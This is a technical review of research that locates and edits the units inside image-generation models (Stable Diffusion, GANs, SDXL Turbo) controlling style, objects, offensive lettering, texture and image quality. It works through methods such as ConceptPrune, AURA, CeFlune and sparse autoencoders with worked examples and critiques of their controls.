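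The choice of reference prompt matters as much as the score. Suppose a researcher compares "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" with "a cat", and the model draws the plain cat as a photograph. The difference then includes everything that separates paintings from photographs, so silencing the top-scoring units could damage Monet's style as well as Van Gogh's. "A painting of a cat" would be a stricter reference.

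### LocoGen: from two layers to a hundred neurons

Basu and colleagues search for layers first, then for neurons. Their prompt-swapping test, LocoGen, gives a few cross-attention layers a prompt without the style. Testing every possible set of layers would take far too long, so LocoGen tests only runs of m neighbouring layers. For each starting layer, it generates a batch of images and averages their CLIP scores against the full prompt. The run with the lowest average is the best candidate for the location of a style or an object.

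For facts, such as who is President of the United States, LocoGen uses a different score. The swapped prompt contains the new name, and LocoGen selects the run whose image is closest to that name. In all cases, Basu and colleagues try several values of m and keep the smallest one that passes a threshold.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 16 cross-attention layers, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled styles, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style, and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects.

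OpenJourney, a Stable Diffusion variant fine-tuned on Midjourney images, had the same locations as version 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture fixes the locations more than the training data does. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights and may have left their layout unchanged. DeepFloyd didn't fit the pattern. The layers that controlled "the British Monarch" started at number 6, and those for "the President of the United States" started at number 12.

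Human evaluators rated each change made through these layers from 1 (no removal) to 5 (complete removal). The headline figure of 92.58% counts every rating above 1, so it includes partial removals. For styles, 37.50% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and only 13.89% were 5. For facts, 59.17% were 5. Swapping the prompt in the style layers therefore usually weakened the style without fully removing it.

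For the neuron experiment, Basu and colleagues stayed inside the style layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. They wrote 57 prompts in the styles of six artists, from Monet to the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski.
2. To study one artist, they put that artist's name into all the prompts, and they made a second set with no artist's name.
3. They took the encoding of the last subject token in each prompt and multiplied it by a key or value matrix, which gave the activation of every neuron.
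4. They computed a z-score for each neuron from its activations in the two sets, and ranked the neurons by its absolute value.
5. During generation they switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 neurons out of 1,280.

When Basu and colleagues switched off the selected neurons, the images became less similar to phrases naming the artist's style, such as "style of Van Gogh", for the artists tested. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also made image quality worse. The researchers suggest that the selected neurons also hold information about other visual attributes.

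The way of scoring offers a second explanation. A high z-score means that a neuron's average differs *reliably* between the two sets of prompts, which is not the same as differing by a lot. Take the score to be the difference between the two averages divided by the spread within each set, and consider two neurons:

| Neuron | Average with the artist's name | Average without it | Spread | Score | Change from the style-free value when set to zero |
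|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.05 | 4 | −4.8 |

Both neurons get the same score. Setting A to zero is ideal because it gives A the value it would have had without the artist's name. Setting B to zero mostly removes a constant, which could spoil the picture even if B had nothing to do with any other attribute. Mean ablation, which would set B to its average over prompts without the style, would show whether the damage comes from removing that constant or from B's role in other attributes.

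Basu and colleagues selected and tested the neurons on essentially the same prompts, so the neurons may suit these 57 scenes better than new ones. They compared the edited images with those from the intact model and the layer swap, but not with images from a model with 100 random neurons silenced, so general damage to the model may account for some of the drop in similarity.

NeurErase works on a similar kind of neuron. According to Li and colleagues, it finds concept-related neurons in the value projections of cross-attention and deactivates them only during the early denoising steps. Since a U-Net's cross-attention values are the same at every step, the information removed from the early steps is still available in the later ones. Any lasting removal must therefore come from the changed latent that the early steps pass on.

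### ConceptPrune: one score worked through

Chavhan and colleagues instead examine the second matrix, W₂, of the feed-forward layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method, ConceptPrune, deletes the weights that matter most for an unwanted concept. Its score comes from Wanda, a technique that shrinks language models by deleting the weights that matter least for ordinary text.

For Van Gogh, the target prompts have the form "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", with various animals and objects in place of the cat, and the reference prompts have the form "a cat". Paired images start from the same noise. At each denoising step, every weight gets the same kind of score as in Liao and colleagues' method, once for each set of prompts:

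$$S_{ij} = |W_{2,ij}| \cdot \lVert h_j \rVert_2$$

Here h_j contains the activations of hidden neuron j over all image positions and all prompts in the set. If a neuron has the activations 1, 3, 5 and 1 for the Van Gogh prompts, its norm is √(1 + 9 + 25 + 1) = 6. If all four activations are 2 for the plain object prompts, the norm is 4. An outgoing weight of −0.5 then scores |−0.5| × 6 = 3 for the Van Gogh prompts and |−0.5| × 4 = 2 for the plain object prompts.

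A weight qualifies if it passes two tests. It has to be in the top k% of its row for the target prompts, and its target score has to be higher than its reference score. Here is a whole row with four weights, with k set to 50% so that two can pass the first test:

| Hidden neuron | Weight | Norm: Van Gogh / plain | Score: Van Gogh / plain | Deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 / 5.5 | 4.0 / 4.4 | No, higher for plain objects |
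| 2 | −0.5 | 6 / 4 | 3.0 / 2.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | 9 / 3 | 1.8 / 0.6 | No, outside the top half |
| 4 | 0.1 | 12 / 10 | 1.2 / 1.0 | No, outside the top half |

The third neuron is three times as active for Van Gogh as for plain objects, which makes it the most specific of the four, but ConceptPrune keeps its connection because the weight is small. The second test is also weak. Both scores contain the same weight, which cancels out, so the test only checks whether the hidden neuron is more active with the concept than without it, and a difference of 0.1% would be enough to pass. ConceptPrune therefore cuts the strong connections of neurons that respond at least slightly more to the concept, and some of these neurons may respond almost as much to plain cats.

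In the last stage, Chavhan and colleagues repeat the selection at the early steps, usually the first 10 of 50, and delete a weight if it qualifies at *any* of them. If 1% of the weights qualified at each of ten steps, the total deleted could range from 1%, if the same weights qualified every time, to 10%, if there were no overlap. In practice, they deleted less than 3% of the weights in the matrices searched, or about 0.12% of all the model's parameters. The deletion is permanent, so a weight selected at an early step is also missing at all the later ones.

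### What the pruned model could no longer draw

Chavhan and colleagues used k = 2% for styles and objects. They prompted the pruned models with the titles of 50 paintings by each of five artists. The average CLIP similarity between image and prompt was 26.9, compared with 42.1 for the original model. On 30,000 unrelated captions, performance declined modestly, with FID rising from 14.5 to 16.9 and CLIP similarity falling from 31.3 to 29.9. Because the prompts named particular paintings, the lower similarity could mean that the model lost the paintings' subjects, such as Dalí's melting watches, as well as the artists' styles.

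Their object test is easier to interpret. They removed one of ten ImageNet classes at a time, generated 500 images per class, and had a classifier name the object. It recognised the removed class in 1.8% of images on average and the remaining classes in 80.4%. UCE, a method that rewrites the key and value matrices of cross-attention, scored 2.7% and 80.2%. The damage was uneven, and removing the English springer, a dog breed, also removed some related breeds. The reference prompts for objects were empty scenes such as "a beach", so the contrast could pick up neurons for dogs in general as well as for springers.

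Chavhan and colleagues also briefly report a reversal of the second test, in which they pruned weights that scored higher for plain objects than for Van Gogh. In their example images, the object disappeared and the style stayed. This is better evidence of specialisation than the erasure scores, because general damage to the network would not remove the style when one set of weights is pruned and the object when the other is. However, they show only example images and don't report how often the reversal worked.

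ConceptPrune was also used to change the gender of people in pictures of 35 professions. It scored weights on prompts such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", then pruned those that scored higher for one of them. This needed a larger edit, with k = 5% and 20 steps. The gender changed in 87% of cases, with a spread of 12 points. In some failures the person disappeared, especially in professions that the model strongly associates with one gender. A neuron that is more active for "man" than for "woman" may also be needed to draw a person.

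Li and colleagues retested ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 200 prompts per concept. They kept only prompts for which the original model had drawn the concept in all five trial images. After pruning for tench, a fish, a classifier found none in any image. ConceptPrune erased parachutes from 93.5% of images, but churches from only 76.0% and Van Gogh's style from 74.5%. General image generation changed little, as the CLIP score on unrelated captions fell from 25.75 to 25.56.

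The same team measured how removing Van Gogh's style affected the styles of Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol. The original model failed to produce a recognisable version of these styles in 6.2% of images, and the pruned model failed in 39.2%. The failure rate for five everyday objects, such as a cup and a bicycle, rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%. So the pruned weights are involved in style, but much of their role is not specific to Van Gogh.

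The plain reference prompts may partly explain the failures for the other styles. They can't be the whole explanation, because ESD, a fine-tuning method that does not select neurons by this contrast, also raised those failures, to 37.0%. The model may use some of the same components to produce different painters' styles.

ConceptPrune did not transfer well to Stable Diffusion 3. Li and colleagues' adaptation had an erasure rate of 97.75%, but the CLIP score on unrelated captions fell from 25.37 to 15.16, so ruined images may account for much of that rate. Even the unedited model had an erasure rate of 31.42%, because Li and colleagues had chosen prompts that worked with the older model. The same method can therefore pick out fairly specific weights in a U-Net but ruin the output of a transformer. The failure might come from the transformer, the settings, or how the team adapted the method.

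Erased concepts can sometimes be brought back, so a pruned model that no longer draws a subject may still contain much of what it needs to draw it.

### Turning neurons down by degrees

Switching a neuron off tests only one level of activity. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) weakened neurons by different amounts. They wanted to stop Stable Diffusion 3 from writing insults on signs and T-shirts while keeping its ability to write harmless words. Their prompts combined 218 templates, such as a panda holding a sign, with 437 offensive words. They kept 100 of these words for testing.

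Kumar and colleagues adapted AURA, a method for making language models less toxic. AURA treats each neuron as a classifier and measures how well its activation separates offensive prompts from harmless ones. This measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random offensive prompt activates the neuron more strongly than a random harmless one. For example, if two offensive prompts give activations of 5 and 3, and two harmless ones give 4 and 1, the offensive prompt's activation is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because a diffusion model runs many times to generate an image, Kumar and colleagues used each neuron's maximum activation over all denoising steps.

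Neurons with an AUROC above 0.5 count as "experts". AURA multiplies each expert's activation by a factor that gets smaller as the neuron's AUROC goes up. Damp, a simpler version, multiplies every expert's activation by the same number. To measure the effect on the generated text, Kumar and colleagues read it with character-recognition software and computed a character-level F1 score, where 100 is a perfect match with the requested word.

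With Damp in a single layer, the results were as follows:

| Scaling factor α | F1, offensive words | F1, harmless words | CLIP score, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 92.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.50 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| 0.30 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| 0.15 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 86.7 |

The effect grows steadily as α falls, which suggests that these neurons contribute to the writing, but they affect harmless words as well as offensive ones. At α = 0.15, offensive words lost 18.7 points and harmless words lost 18.0. Only the mildest setting was at all selective, with offensive words losing 4.0 points and harmless words 1.5, but it left the insults almost perfectly legible.

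This lack of selectivity is less surprising given the low cut-off for counting a neuron as an expert, an AUROC of 0.5. Neurons unrelated to offensiveness would have AUROCs near 0.5, and about half of them would be above it by chance. AURA barely dampens a neuron at 0.51, because its dampening depends on the AUROC, whereas Damp scales that neuron just as much as one at 0.95. If Kumar and colleagues kept the same cut-off in this test, Damp could have weakened around half of the layer.

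AURA itself had almost no effect on that one layer. Offensive words went from 92.6 to 92.1, and harmless words from 90.0 to 90.4. Over a whole type of layer it had a large effect, again on both kinds of word:

| Where AURA was applied in Stable Diffusion 3 | F1 lost, offensive words | F1 lost, harmless words | CLIP score lost, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, feed-forward layers | 33.51 | 32.90 | 0.21 |
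| Image model, attention layers | 36.91 | 32.29 | 0.22 |
| Image model, feed-forward layers | 34.80 | 39.80 | about 0.2–0.5 |
| Image model, both | 38.10 | 36.40 | 0.22 |

(For the third row, the "before" and "after" CLIP scores in the paper differ by 0.48, although it prints a change of 0.20.)

Editing the attention layers gave the best result, with offensive words losing 4.6 points more than harmless ones. In the feed-forward layers, the edit did more harm to the words it was meant to protect. Kumar and colleagues' main text names the text encoder's feed-forward layers as the best site, but their appendix names the attention layers, as the numbers support. Even when the attention layers were edited, the harmless text was badly misspelt. The model dropped the "r" from "Spread Joy" and added extra letters to "Knowledge is Power".

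The CLIP score fell by only 0.22 points, even though the F1 score for spelling harmless words fell by a third. This is presumably because a picture of a panda with a sign still largely matches its prompt when the sign is misspelt. Strong dampening in one layer did less damage to spelling but lowered the CLIP score by 5.0 points, probably because the neurons in that layer affect more of the picture than its lettering. Ranking these two edits by CLIP score alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for damage to text.

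Other models reacted differently. In FLUX, AURA on the attention layers took 1.60 points off offensive words and 3.37 off harmless ones, so both stayed legible. In SD-XL, it took off 7.88 and 7.89 points, respectively. Kumar and colleagues only turned neurons down, so their results don't show whether amplifying the same neurons would make a model write more insults or just write differently. Amplification would help test selectivity, because there is no obvious reason why amplifying a neuron that only keeps lettering intact would produce an insult the prompt didn't ask for.

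### CeFlune: comparing a concept with an empty prompt

All these methods look for units that are more active, or at least differently active, when the concept is in the prompt. CeFlune, the erasure method of Li and colleagues, instead looks at how the response of whole linear modules changes over the denoising steps. The team took the idea from brain imaging, where researchers compare scans of the same person doing a task and at rest. For the model, a prompt such as "parachute" stands in for the task, and an empty prompt stands in for rest.

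For each module, CeFlune computes a statistic ψ for the input and the output at every step, and takes the output's value minus the input's as the response. When none of the activations is zero, ψ comes down to

$$\psi(h) = \frac{\sum_n |h_n|}{\lVert h \rVert_2}.$$

This measures how evenly the activity is spread. Doubling every activation doesn't change it, so h = (3, 4) gives 7/5 = 1.4 and h = (6, 8) gives 14/10 = 1.4. If all the activity is in one place, as in h = (5, 0), CeFlune also multiplies by the share of non-zero entries, which gives 0.5.

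Li and colleagues average the responses over 60 random seeds to get two curves for each module, one for the concept and one for the empty prompt. They then select the modules whose two curves have no significant rank correlation. Rank correlation depends only on order. A module whose response goes 1, 2, 3, 4 without the concept and 10, 20, 30, 40 with it has a perfect correlation, so CeFlune would not select it despite the tenfold difference. CeFlune could also select a module whose response is erratic whatever the prompt, because failing to find a correlation does not show that the concept changed anything.

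The selection becomes more stable with more seeds. Li and colleagues compared the modules chosen for "parachute" from fewer seeds with those chosen from all 60, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared modules divided by the number that appear in either set. The similarity was 19.78% with one seed, 44.84% with 20 and 83.33% with 50. Some agreement was inevitable because the smaller samples were subsets of the full 60.

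CeFlune selected six of the roughly 264 linear modules in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the parachute and six for the church. The six parachute modules contain 11.17 million parameters. Across 40 concepts, the modules selected for some pairs from unrelated categories had a Jaccard similarity of up to 0.71, which is the similarity of two sets of six that share five modules. Such shared modules can hardly be specific to one concept, so Li and colleagues advise against simply deleting them.

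They instead fine-tune the modules to move the model's predictions for the concept away from it. On average over six concepts, this raised the erasure rate from 14.17% to 96.83% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 31.42% to 96.83% in Stable Diffusion 3. It worked less well in Stable Diffusion 2 and SD-XL, with rates of 76.8% and 74.6%. The average CLIP score on unrelated captions fell only from 25.75 to 24.57 in version 1.4, but the score after erasing parachutes was 19.58.

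CeFlune also damaged other painters' styles less often than ConceptPrune. After it erased Van Gogh, the failure rate for the five other styles was 22.8%. However, the CLIP score for those prompts dropped from 31.54 to 24.93, compared with 28.44 for ConceptPrune, so which method did less damage depends on the measure. Erasing five concepts at once was harder than erasing each alone, with an average erasure rate of 83.9% compared with 96.2%.

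Li and colleagues ran the control that the LocoGen neuron experiment lacks. They fine-tuned randomly chosen modules in the same way, and they also tried silencing the selected modules without any training:

| Edit in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average erasure rate | CLIP score, unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.17% | 25.75 |
| Fine-tune random modules, same number | 67.11% | 25.09 |
| Fine-tune random modules, similar number of parameters | 74.47% | 25.16 |
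| Fine-tune selected modules | 96.83% | 24.57 |
| Set the weights of selected modules to zero | 87.50% | 21.47 |
| Replace their outputs with those for an empty prompt | 83.33% | 17.45 |

Fine-tuning the selected modules erases the concept more often than fine-tuning the better of the two random sets, by 22 points. But fine-tuning random modules already provides roughly three-quarters of the gain over the unedited model, so most of the erasure in this experiment comes from the training. A high erasure rate after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the method located the concept.

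Replacing a module's output with its output for an empty prompt (last row) did the most damage, although it should be a mild edit, much like mean ablation. The CLIP scores come from ordinary captions, and this edit discards whatever the module would have contributed for those captions. If the six modules process every prompt, replacing their output would harm every prompt, which fits the overlap between concepts.

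### Coarser sites

Some researchers work with layers or blocks rather than individual neurons. Basu and colleagues' editing method, LocoEdit, rewrites the key and value matrices in the layers that LocoGen identifies, so that the encoding of "Van Gogh" produces the output that "a painting" used to produce. A formula gives the new weights directly, without training. On 320 generic prompts, such as an object on a beach, the edited model's CLIP score was 29.99 after a style edit and 29.40 after an object edit, compared with 30.04 before editing. Their example images suggest that, for objects and facts, editing only the identified layers works better than editing every layer.

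Layers that control an attribute can still be hard to edit. In DeepFloyd, Basu and colleagues could remove an attribute by swapping the prompt in a few layers, but LocoEdit produced meaningless images when they applied it to those same layers. They attribute this to the T5 text encoder, in which every token can attend to all the others. LocoEdit changes the response to a single token, but in DeepFloyd the information about the style is spread over several.

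In diffusion transformers, the natural coarse unit is the block. Li and colleagues mention one method that localises concepts to particular blocks, then fine-tunes those blocks to erase the concepts. They also tested RAZOR, which uses gradients to choose modules in the text encoder, and found that it barely changed Stable Diffusion 3, with an average erasure rate of 34.08% compared with 31.42% for the unedited model.

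The table below lists the main edits. Erasure rates and similarity scores come from different tests, so only rows credited to the same team are directly comparable.

| Model | Unit | Number edited | Effect on the target | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Basu and colleagues) | Cross-attention layer, given another prompt | 2 of 16 | Style usually weaker, seldom gone | Not measured for the swap itself |
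| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Basu and colleagues) | Key or value neuron | 30, 50 or 100 of 1,280 | More style lost with each increase | Worse image quality with each increase |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Chavhan and colleagues) | Single weight in W₂ | About 0.12% of all parameters | Similarity to artist prompts from 42.1 to 26.9 | FID from 14.5 to 16.9; related dog breeds lost |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (Kumar and colleagues) | "Expert" neurons in attention layers, dampened by AURA | Depends on AUROC | F1 for offensive words from 92.6 to 55.7 | F1 for harmless words from 90.0 to 57.7 |
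| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (Li and colleagues, testing ConceptPrune) | Single weight in W₂ | 0.99 million for the parachute | Average erasure rate of 88.17% | CLIP score from 25.75 to 25.56; other painters often lost |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (Li and colleagues) | Linear module, set to zero | 6 for the parachute, with 11.17 million parameters | Average erasure rate of 87.50% | CLIP score from 25.75 to 21.47 |

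The last two rows compare fine and coarse units most cleanly, because the model, concepts and measurements are the same and both edits set weights to zero. The two edits erase the concepts about equally often, but deleting scattered weights lowers the CLIP score by 0.19 points, while deleting whole modules lowers it by 4.28. The methods also choose their targets by different rules and in different layers, so unit size may not be the only reason for the gap. But a module with nearly two million weights probably has many functions, and a detector that checks for only one of them will count the edit as a success even though it removes them all.

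## Which units affect texture, colour and overall image quality?

Comparing prompts is little help in finding the units that affect image quality. A researcher looking for Van Gogh neurons can compare prompts with and without the painter's name, but no two prompts differ only in whether a table's grain is believable or a face is smeared. Researchers who study texture, colour and quality therefore look at where or how often a unit is active, switch on one unit alone to see what appears in the image, or remove whole blocks.

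### Channels that draw objects and neurons that cause flaws

Several of these methods go back to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator that turns a random vector into a picture in a single pass. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied GANs trained on photographs of scenes such as churches, kitchens and living rooms. Their unit is one channel of a layer. To find out what a channel was related to, they enlarged its map to the size of the picture and kept the positions above a threshold. They then compared this area A with the area B that a segmentation model had labelled as, say, a table:

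$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the channel covers 60 pixels, the table covers 80, and 40 pixels are in both, the score is 40/100 = 0.4. One channel in a GAN trained on dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables had many different colours, materials and shapes.

A channel can activate wherever a table appears without helping to generate it, so Bau and colleagues also edited the channels. They set a group of channels to zero, then forced the same group to a fixed value, and measured the difference in how much of the object appeared. As they zeroed more tree channels in the church GAN, more trees vanished but the buildings stayed. They also found channels that caused visible flaws, and zeroing these improved the images.

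In a GAN with 14 convolutional layers, almost no channel in the first layer matched an object. Many channels in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects, and channels from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, suspected that rarely active neurons cause many of the flaws. They ran GANs on 30,000 random vectors and computed each neuron's activation rate, the share of runs in which its value is above zero. A neuron here is one channel at one position, so even the smallest layer they edited has 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 neurons. To repair an image, they went through the chosen layers in order, set every active neuron with a rate below a cut-off to zero, and passed the result to the next layer.

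They tested the repair on faces from StyleGAN2. From 10,000 generated faces they picked out 1,300 with visible flaws, and computed the FID of these faces against 10,000 real photographs:

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layers 0, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Active in at most 10% of runs | 48.7 | 41.5 | 40.3 |
| Active in at most 30% of runs | 44.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 |
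| Active in at most 50% of runs | 36.3 | 33.4 | 38.5 |
| Active in more than 70% of runs | 74.1 | 118.6 | 155.1 |
| Random 30% of the active neurons | 43.5 | 55.4 | 178.0 |

Zeroing rare neurons in three layers, with a cut-off of 30%, lowered the FID to 29.6, whereas zeroing random neurons in the same layers ruined the faces. The choice of neurons therefore matters. The evidence for this is weaker in layer 0 alone, where zeroing random neurons improved the FID slightly more than zeroing rare ones.

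The size and severity of the edits may explain part of the gap. The random set may differ in size from the rare set. Zeroing also tends to change a rare neuron less. If a neuron is positive in only a fifth of images, its usual value is zero or less, so setting it to zero brings it closer to that value. Zeroing a neuron that is nearly always active removes a signal that later layers depend on.

The rare neurons do more than cause flaws. Choi and colleagues ranked 50,000 generated faces by how many rare neurons were active, and compared the top and bottom 2,000. The faces with the most active rare neurons scored lower on a measure of realism (0.762 against 0.909) but higher on a measure of variety (0.476 against 0.215). When they extended the edit to later layers, one face lost most of its background and got a different hairstyle. Zeroing rare neurons therefore probably makes faces more typical.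 More typical faces improve the FID of a flawed set, but that score doesn't measure what the edit would do to the 8,700 faces without flaws.

### Structure and detail in a U-Net

In the second half of a diffusion U-Net, where the latent grid gets larger again, each stage has two inputs. The backbone input x comes from the coarser stage before it, and the skip input h carries fine detail directly from the first half of the network. FreeU, a method by Si, Huang and colleagues, scales the two separately, x → bx and h → sh. Only the backbone features have passed through the coarsest grid, so one would expect b to affect mainly the overall structure and s mainly the fine detail.

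The two factors are not independent tests, however, because multiplying x by 1.2 gives the next layer the same mixture as dividing h by 1.2, except in overall size. A normalisation layer removes much of that difference. Scaling a whole group of channels also can't show which of them matter.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, used finer units. They studied SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that read the prompt through cross-attention. The team removed the update of one block at a time for five prompts and compared the pictures by eye. Four blocks seemed to matter most:

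- *down.2.1*, before the middle of the network, affected the whole composition, including the size, orientation and framing of objects.
- *mid.0*, in the middle, had a subtle effect that the team found hard to put into words.
- *up.0.0*, just after the middle, seemed to add local details and left the composition mostly intact.
- *up.0.1*, which comes next, seemed to add most of the colours and textures.

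Five prompts judged by eye are weak evidence, so Surkov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features for each block. The training data were the vectors that the block adds to the running representation, taken at 256 positions for each of 1.5 million prompts. The features were more specific than ordinary neurons. Pictures that strongly activated the same feature had an average CLIP similarity to one another of 0.70 to 0.76, depending on the block, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for neurons and 0.57 for random pictures.

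### One feature and an empty prompt

To see what a feature draws by itself, Surkov and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt and replaced the block's whole update with that one feature:

$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \gamma\,k\,\mu\,f$$

Here D^in is the input to the block at position (i, j), f is the feature's direction, and μ is its average strength when active. The autoencoder normally uses k = 10 features at each position, so multiplying by k makes up for the nine missing features. The factor γ adjusts the strength and is normally 1. With γ = 1 and μ = 3, the block adds only 30f at every position. The other blocks still run as usual, so they also affect the picture. Without any edit, the empty prompt produced something like a green and brown painting of nature.

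With an empty prompt, features of down.2.1 often produced recognisable things. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, captioned each feature from the pictures that activated it in ordinary use. The empty-prompt pictures matched these captions with a CLIP similarity of 0.19. The pictures used to write the captions scored only slightly higher, at 0.21, and random pictures scored 0.12. Features of up.0.1 produced pictures that looked like textures, and those of up.0.0 produced abstract images that were hard to relate to anything.

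Surkov and colleagues then measured three properties across many features of each block:

| Block | Texture score | Colour spread | Change in the two areas, at strength −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 | 148.2 and 116.0 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 | 69.2 and 32.2 |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 | 105.3 and 38.4 |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 | 125.0 and 26.8 |
| Random pictures | 0.13 | 90.7 | – |

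The *texture score* is the CLIP similarity between a feature's empty-prompt picture and the word "texture". Block up.0.1 scores highest, above even a collection of real texture photographs, which scored 0.18. The score therefore probably measures something more general than texture, such as the absence of any object. The test also somewhat favours texture, because it adds the same vector at every position, which tends to make the picture look like a surface. But all four blocks were tested in the same way, so the order of their scores is still informative.

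The *colour spread* is measured on unedited pictures. For each feature, the team averaged the colours of the pixels where it was active, weighting each pixel by the strength of the activation, and then computed the average distance of those pixels from that colour using the same weights. Suppose a feature has strength 3 at a pixel with a red value of 200 and strength 1 at a pixel with a red value of 160, and both pixels have the same green and blue values. The average red value is 190, the distances are 10 and 30, and the spread is (3 × 10 + 1 × 30)/4 = 15. The largest possible distance between two colours is 765.

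Features of up.0.1 had the smallest colour spread, which is consistent with many of them representing a colour, but the difference from the other blocks is only about 12 points. A feature that is active in a small patch will also tend to have a small spread, because neighbouring pixels often have similar colours. This analysis therefore shows that up.0.1 features correlate with colour slightly more than the others do. The team's example edits are better evidence that these features control colour. Weakening one feature turned an area blue, and strengthening it turned the area orange. Weakening and strengthening two features that governed light and shadow also had opposite effects.

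### How far an edit spreads

The last column of the table concerns *locality*. Surkov and colleagues weakened a feature in proportion to its original strength at each position, then measured how much the pixels changed inside and outside the area where it had been active. The edit made no direct change where the feature's strength was zero, so any change there must have spread from other positions through later layers.

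The paper is inconsistent about which number in each pair is the change inside the edited area and which is the change outside it. The table's caption lists the change outside first, but Surkov and colleagues write that edits to up.0.0 and up.0.1 have a stronger effect inside. Their example images support the stronger effect inside. In one, they painted several textures onto separate parts of a picture through up.0.1, and the rest stayed almost the same. The larger number in each pair is therefore probably the change inside.

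On that reading, weakening an up.0.1 feature changed its own area 4.7 times as much as the rest of the picture, compared with 2.7 times for up.0.0 and 1.3 times for down.2.1. At strength +10 the order was the same, with ratios of 2.8, 2.4 and 1.2. This is the clearest difference between the blocks. It is what one would expect if down.2.1 affects composition, because moving or resizing an object also changes the background.

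Surkov and colleagues propose that down.2.1 determines the composition, up.0.0 adds detail, and up.0.1 adds colour, texture and style. They are less sure about mid.0, which may encode more abstract information, such as where something lies within an object. These roles overlap somewhat. GPT-4o's captions for down.2.1 include "Rustic or Natural Wooden Textures or Surfaces" and one that mentions the textures and folds of textiles, so a texture that belongs to a particular material may already be present in the composition block.

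They also tested the blocks by moving features from one image to another. They generated two images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig" instead of "bunny". They ranked the features by how much their share of the activity differed between the two animals, then added the pig's top features and subtracted the bunny's while the model was generating the bunny image. The test covered nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples of each.

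Most of the selected features came from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for changes to objects, content and pose. Few came from down.2.1, which surprised the team because its features had strong effects in their other experiments. This is probably because the two images share their noise and most of their prompt, so they already have nearly the same composition. The counts also show where activity differed, not how much each block contributed to the change in the picture.

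The edits worked fairly well. In eight of the nine categories, editing SAE features brought the image closer to the new prompt than editing neurons did, for the same amount of overall change. The exception was deleting objects, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere instead of disappearing.

The same features also worked in the ordinary SDXL model, which uses many more steps and classifier-free guidance. Adding a tiger-texture feature to both the prompted and unprompted runs had no visible effect, even at double strength. Adding it to the prompted run alone worked, and adding it to the prompted run while subtracting it from the unprompted one worked best. This order follows from the guidance formula. If adding the feature shifts a run's prediction by δ and subtracting it shifts the prediction by −δ, then at a guidance scale of 7.5 the three methods shift the combined prediction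 by δ, 7.5δ and 14δ respectively. If Surkov and colleagues had tried only the first method, they might have concluded that the feature was unrelated to texture.

### Reading layers without editing them

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram looked for a similar order in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but did not edit any generated images. They gave the model real photographs with a little noise added, along with an empty prompt, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several layers. They then checked which photographs activated each feature most strongly.

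In photographs of cats and dogs, features at the bottleneck, the coarsest part of the U-Net, grouped animals in similar positions. Two stages later, in a layer called up_ft1, many features responded to one breed, such as Persian cats. In the next stage, up_ft2, features responded to textures such as grass. A small classifier correctly identified the breed in 69.97% of photographs when trained on activations from the bottleneck, and in 88.61% when trained on those from up_ft1.

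The best layer depended on the task, however. Kim and colleagues also measured how mixed the classes were among the ten photographs that activated a feature most. The measure is the standard deviation of the class labels, so lower means purer:

| Photographs | bottleneck | up_ft0 | up_ft1 | up_ft2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 9.48 | 9.90 | 8.59 | 9.67 |
| Caltech-101 objects | 9.35 | 15.65 | 21.33 | 25.61 |
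| ImageNet | 25.35 | 29.10 | 34.3 | 36.38 |

The up_ft1 layer was purest for breeds, which differ in small details, but the bottleneck was much purer for Caltech-101, presumably because a coarse outline is enough to tell apart classes as different as elephants and sailing ships. So one dataset isn't enough to determine which layer holds "the object".

The purity measure is also flawed if the labels are class numbers, because it then depends on how the classes are numbered. A feature that responds equally to classes 3 and 4 would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that responds equally to classes 3 and 30 would have one of 13.5, although both mix two classes. The gaps for Caltech-101 are probably too large for the numbering to explain, but it could easily account for the gap of about one point for cats and dogs, where the classifier results are better evidence.

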